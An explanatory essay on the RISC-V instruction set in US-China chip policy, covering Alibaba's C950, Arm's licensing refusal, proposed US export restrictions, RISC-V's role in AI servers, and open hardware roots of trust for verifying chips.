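An instruction set architecture (ISA) is the list of commands a processor can carry out, with an exact pattern of ones and zeros for each. In RISC-V, the pattern 0000000 00111 00110 000 00101 0110011 means "add the numbers in storage slots 6 and 7 and put the result in slot 5". Engineers can choose which circuits do the sum and how many sums the chip does at once. Software written for one ISA runs on every processor that follows it, so the same copy of Windows works on both Intel's and AMD's x86 processors.

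The XuanTie C950, a server processor that Alibaba unveiled in March 2026, shows how the ISA differs from the processor design and the factory process:

| Level | In the C950 | Who could cut Alibaba off |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction set | RISC-V | Nobody |
| Processor design | Alibaba's own, which reads eight instructions at a time and handles each in 16 stages | Suppliers of design software |
| Factory process | 5-nanometre | The foundry and the governments it answers to |

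Alibaba did not name the foundry, according to TechRepublic's *Alibaba Launches New Chip Built for AI Agents, Cloud Tasks*.

RISC-V is an open instruction set, though journalists and politicians often call it an open-source chip, which is misleading. RISC-V International, the non-profit that maintains the standard, publishes only specifications, not processor designs. Some universities and companies publish RISC-V designs, but the fastest designs are mostly proprietary.

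### Arm's designs as a lever

Arm licenses its instruction set and ready-made processor designs. In December 2022 the Financial Times reported that Arm had decided not to sell its most powerful server designs, the Neoverse V series, to Alibaba because it expected the US and British governments to refuse export licences. The decision made processor design look like another chokepoint. Warner (2025), a Democratic senator, pointed out in a letter to the Commerce Department that Chinese companies using RISC-V don't need a licence for an American or British instruction set that the department could withhold.

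Arm licenses both an instruction set and ready-made processor core designs, and RISC-V replaces only the instruction set. A company that can't license Arm's Neoverse V cores still has to design an equally fast core or license one from another company. SiFive, the best-known seller of ready-made RISC-V designs, is American, and US export rules can cover its unpublished designs like any other American technology.

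The lever was also fairly weak before RISC-V matured. Alibaba launched a server processor using Arm technology in 2021, and Arm's refusal affected only Arm's top designs. Huawei designs its own processors around Arm's instruction set, Hygon makes x86 processors under an old licence from AMD, and Loongson has its own instruction set. Alibaba announced its first RISC-V processor in 2019, three years before Arm's refusal, so the refusal can't have started that work, though it may have made it more urgent.

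Alibaba says the C950 is more than three times as fast as its predecessor and the first RISC-V processor to score above 70 on SPECint 2006, a standard speed test. The test's publisher retired it in 2018, so the score is hard to compare with those of newer Western processors. Sharwood (2026) judged that the C950 was probably years behind them.

### Why a published standard is hard to control

US export rules generally don't cover technology that anyone can obtain and pass on freely. Warner wrote that the Commerce Department has historically read its regulations as not applying to most open-source technology. The RISC-V specification has been public since 2011, and its inventors filed no patents on it. Even if Commerce changed its reading, Chinese companies would still have their copies and could keep using them without updates or technical support.

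The organisation behind the standard has also left the United States. The RISC-V Foundation, incorporated in Delaware, began in 2015 with 36 founding members. Its chief executive, Calista Redmond, said in 2019 that members around the world would be more comfortable if the foundation were incorporated elsewhere. The board approved the move unanimously but did not reveal which members had asked for it, according to Slashdot's *RISC-V Foundation Moving to Switzerland Over Trade Curb Fears*. RISC-V International, a Swiss association, replaced the foundation in March 2020.

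CSIS's *Sustaining Standards Leadership* states that the foundation moved to avoid breaching US sanctions on Huawei and other Chinese members. RISC-V International denies that any one country or company prompted the move. It first mentioned the plan in December 2018, five months before Washington restricted Huawei, so those restrictions can't have been the original motive, though general worry about a trade war could have been.

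RISC-V International's move to Switzerland changed less than its critics assume. American engineers remain subject to US law wherever the association is based, and the specification was already outside export controls because it was public. The move mainly makes it harder for the US government to order the association to expel a member or stop publishing. As CSIS points out, the government can still restrict what American companies contribute.

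### What Congress asked for

In October 2023 several lawmakers, mostly Republicans, called for this. Reuters' *RISC-V technology emerges as battleground in US-China tech war* (2023) quotes Michael McCaul, then chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, accusing China of "abusing RISC-V" to get around American dominance in chip design. The next month, a bipartisan group asked the Commerce Secretary to require any American to get an export licence before working with China on RISC-V, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Gallagher, Rubio, Select Committee Members Urge Sec. Raimondo to Safeguard American Chip* (2023). The group described chip design as a chokepoint that export controls had already exploited and noted that China reportedly accounted for half of RISC-V chips shipped in 2022.

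The department replied in April 2024 that it was reviewing the risks and would have to avoid harming American companies in the international RISC-V groups, according to the South China Morning Post's *Tech war*.

The main objection to a licence requirement is that it would shut Americans out of RISC-V while leaving it available in China. CSIS expects that American companies would lose influence over a standard some of them would still need, and that the standard might split into incompatible versions. Some companies might move abroad. In bunnie studios' *Regarding Proposed US Restrictions on RISC-V*, an open letter to President Biden, an American hardware designer whose own products depend on RISC-V raises similar concerns on behalf of small businesses.

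The Commerce Department's experience with Huawei supports the objection. After it restricted Huawei in 2019, many American companies held back in standards meetings that Huawei attended, because they were unsure what they could lawfully discuss. Their holding back was giving Huawei more influence, so in June 2020 the department issued a rule allowing them to share some technology in those meetings.

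The lawmakers also think Chinese engineers gain American expertise by taking part in the working groups. CSIS replies that companies compete on their processor designs and don't share them when they agree on a new command. Serge Leef, a DARPA programme manager, thought RISC-V might save China 20 years of engineering. That estimate seems too high for the specification alone, because most of the engineering goes into designing a fast processor and writing software for it.

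Warner made a narrower proposal in September 2025, to keep the exemption for genuine open-source projects but supervise groups that give leading roles to Chinese companies under US restrictions. By his count, Chinese companies held nearly half the seats on RISC-V International's board, and two of them, Huawei and Phytium, were on the Commerce Department's list of restricted companies. CSIS counted 12 Chinese and 9 American organisations among the association's 24 premier members.

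Warner suggested using the Commerce Department's "deemed export" authority, which treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national as exporting it to that person's country. But that authority covers only technology the regulations already control, so Commerce would first have to decide that contributions to a public standard no longer count as published. That decision would affect many other open projects.

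Neither the Commerce Department nor Congress appears to have restricted RISC-V since then. According to Faisal, the chip measures meant for the 2026 defence bill concern AI chips.

### Which parts of an AI server use it

An AI server contains several kinds of processor, and RISC-V has made very different progress in each:

| Part | What it does | Usual instruction set | RISC-V in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
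| Host processor | Runs the operating system and gives the accelerators work | x86 or Arm | First server designs |
| Control cores | Manage tasks inside accelerators, drives and network cards | Arm or the maker's own | Already common |
| Accelerator's calculation units | Do the arithmetic for AI models | The maker's own | Start-ups such as Tenstorrent, partly |

An open standard changes little for the calculation units, the parts that matter most for AI, because designers never needed anyone's permission to write their own instructions for them. Nvidia, Google and Huawei each do so. Nvidia changes its machine code between generations, and CUDA translates programs for each new chip. Even Tenstorrent, a North American start-up that fills its accelerators with small RISC-V cores, uses them largely to direct separate circuits that multiply matrices.

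Alibaba's chip subsidiary, T-Head, sells RISC-V processors but built its newest accelerator, the Zhenwu V900, on a proprietary design, according to *Chinese company unveils new-generation AI chip* (Zhang, 2026). Alibaba plans to start mass production of the V900 in early 2027.

China's shortage of AI computing power comes from limits on chip fabrication and memory, which RISC-V does not ease. A RISC-V accelerator needs the same advanced factory lines, high-bandwidth memory and design software as any other accelerator, and the performance thresholds in the export rules apply to it too.

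RISC-V could remove US leverage over AI only in host processors, where the United States already lacks a firm chokepoint. Nvidia's standard rack combines 72 GPUs with 36 Arm-based host processors. If Washington stopped sales of x86 and Arm server processors to China, Chinese data centres would need local substitutes. They already have several, to which RISC-V adds another, and host processors usually cost far less than the accelerators they serve.

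### How far adoption has gone

China's market for RISC-V main control chips, which run a device as a whole, grew from 1.1 billion yuan in 2021 to 37.7 billion in 2025. The consultancy Frost & Sullivan expects it to reach 219.4 billion by 2030, according to *RISC-V summit in Shenzhen highlights China's booming chip design industry* (Zhang, 2026). The 2025 figure is about $5.5 billion, roughly what Nvidia took in every four or five days in its latest quarter.

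RISC-V looks much bigger when measured by units shipped. 快科技's *美国封锁也挡不住！中美科技巨头联手打造RISC-V统一芯片生态* (2026) reports that Ni Guangnan, a Chinese computer scientist who has long promoted RISC-V, said it had 25 per cent of the world's processor market by January 2026. He was probably counting units, in which case a controller costing a few cents counts as much as a server processor costing thousands of dollars. TrendForce noted in March 2026 that RISC-V had not yet reached the core of high-performance computing.

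The Chinese government has encouraged the shift to RISC-V. Reuters reported in March 2025 that it planned to issue guidance promoting RISC-V chips nationwide. The Beijing Open-Source Chip Research Institute, whose members include Tencent and Alibaba, is developing a RISC-V processor called XiangShan. Export controls are probably one reason for RISC-V's growth in China, but they don't explain all of it, because American and Korean companies have adopted it too, mainly to save money and add their own instructions.

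RISC-V servers have lagged partly because the instruction set is easy to modify. Chip designers added their own instructions, so an operating system adapted to one company's chip might not work on another's. TMTPost's *一步一个脚印，RISC-V落地生根* describes the result as many prototypes and few commercial products.

RISC-V International has been fixing this in two steps. In October 2024 it approved RVA23, a list of instructions that every general-purpose RISC-V processor should support, including those for running several operating systems on one chip. In June 2026 it added a server standard, which covers how servers start up, connect to other hardware and report faults. One version of Linux should then run on compliant servers from any maker. TMTPost still expects x86 and Arm to keep most high-end general computing, because moving software would be too expensive for customers.

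### Nvidia's support for RISC-V hosts

In July 2025 Nvidia announced at a conference in Shanghai that it was adapting CUDA to work with RISC-V host processors. RISC-V International's *Nvidia to bring CUDA platform support to the RISC-V* (2025) notes that Nvidia gave no release date and that the work depended on someone building RISC-V processors suitable for data centres. Frans Sijstermans, the Nvidia vice-president in charge, told RISC-V International that his team had to test on simulated machines because real ones didn't exist.

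Cao, in *Nvidia to support RISC-V processors*, expected this support to help China's drive for self-sufficiency. It would help Chinese makers of host processors, but a Chinese server with a RISC-V host and Nvidia GPUs would still depend on Nvidia for GPUs that both the US and Chinese governments restrict. For an American official who wants China to keep using American accelerators, that dependence arguably justifies the help to Chinese processor makers.

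In January 2026 SiFive agreed to build Nvidia's NVLink interconnect into its designs, so that RISC-V processors could connect directly to Nvidia's GPUs. In April Nvidia joined a $400 million funding round that valued SiFive at $3.65 billion, according to Harold's *SiFive raises again as CPUs return to the center*. A cloud company could then pair Nvidia's accelerators with a processor that doesn't depend on Intel, AMD or Arm, but Nvidia would own the technology connecting the two.

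### Did Arm push its customers away?

Large American companies have been buying RISC-V specialists. According to 快科技, Meta paid $2 billion for Rivos in October 2025, and Qualcomm bought Ventana, which designs fast RISC-V processors, that December. Both purchases came before Arm started selling its own chips, which Claw Times dates to March 2026.

Arm's conduct may still have pushed some licensees toward RISC-V, because they already knew about SoftBank's purchase of Ampere and Arm's lawsuit against Qualcomm. But most of the interest in RISC-V is older. Nvidia began replacing its own control cores with RISC-V in 2015, and by October 2024 it expected to ship a billion RISC-V cores across its products. TMTPost attributes Qualcomm's shift to Arm's fees and its limits on customisation, which matter most in cheap devices such as watches.

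Arm's change of business therefore probably strengthened a trend that costs had started. It also gave SiFive a selling point, because SiFive still only licenses designs, as Arm used to. Arm's customers haven't left, though. Nvidia still builds its data-centre processors on Arm's instruction set and lists Arm beside SiFive among its NVLink partners.

The purchases show that an open standard doesn't prevent vertical integration. RISC-V lets a start-up design a processor without a license from Arm, but two of the strongest RISC-V start-ups now belong to companies that will use the engineers largely for their own products, and Nvidia owns part of a third.

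### Designs that a rival can inspect

An open security processor would let Chinese engineers read the design themselves. This is an advantage for a government that wants tracking functions in chips, since Beijing suspected back doors in the H20, but the debate about China usually leaves it out.

Two such designs already exist: OpenTitan, which Google helped found in 2018, and Caliptra, which AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia announced in 2022. Each is a "root of trust", a small processor that starts before the rest of the chip. It holds a secret key, checks that the firmware carries a valid signature, and can send a signed report of what the chip is running. OpenTitan's first design was a separate security chip, while Caliptra is a block that designers build into larger data-centre chips.

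Both use RISC-V cores. Arm's licences generally don't let customers publish the processor designs they buy, so a team that wants to publish everything needs an open instruction set.

A root of trust could also sign the random numbers that landmark servers send in location checks. A small designer could use one of these blocks without paying for a licence. In principle, publishing the design doesn't make the key easier to steal, because the protection depends on keeping the key secret, not the circuits.

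Huawei could use the same block. If the US and China ever agreed to count accelerators, each could check the other's chips with a mechanism that its own engineers had read and tested, which would not be possible with a proprietary American design.

A manufacturer could, however, publish one design and make a different chip. To check, inspectors would have to take chips apart, which destroys them, and compare them with the published design. If the manufacturer had altered one chip in a hundred, inspectors who opened 300 at random would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one altered chip, assuming they could recognise the change. At $40,000 a chip, that would cost $12 million. If it had altered one in 10,000, they would need to open about 30,000 chips, worth $1.2 billion, for the same chance.

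Caliptra also makes up only a small part of an accelerator. The designer keeps the rest secret, and it could contain a back door. An open design doesn't determine who signs the firmware either, so a buyer in Beijing would still have to trust whoever holds the signing key, unless the US and Chinese governments both had to sign.

The licensing requirement that lawmakers proposed in 2023 would have hindered this work, because Americans would have needed the Commerce Department's permission to develop a RISC-V security block with Chinese engineers. The US government would probably grant permission once it had decided to negotiate, but engineers would need to start years before that.
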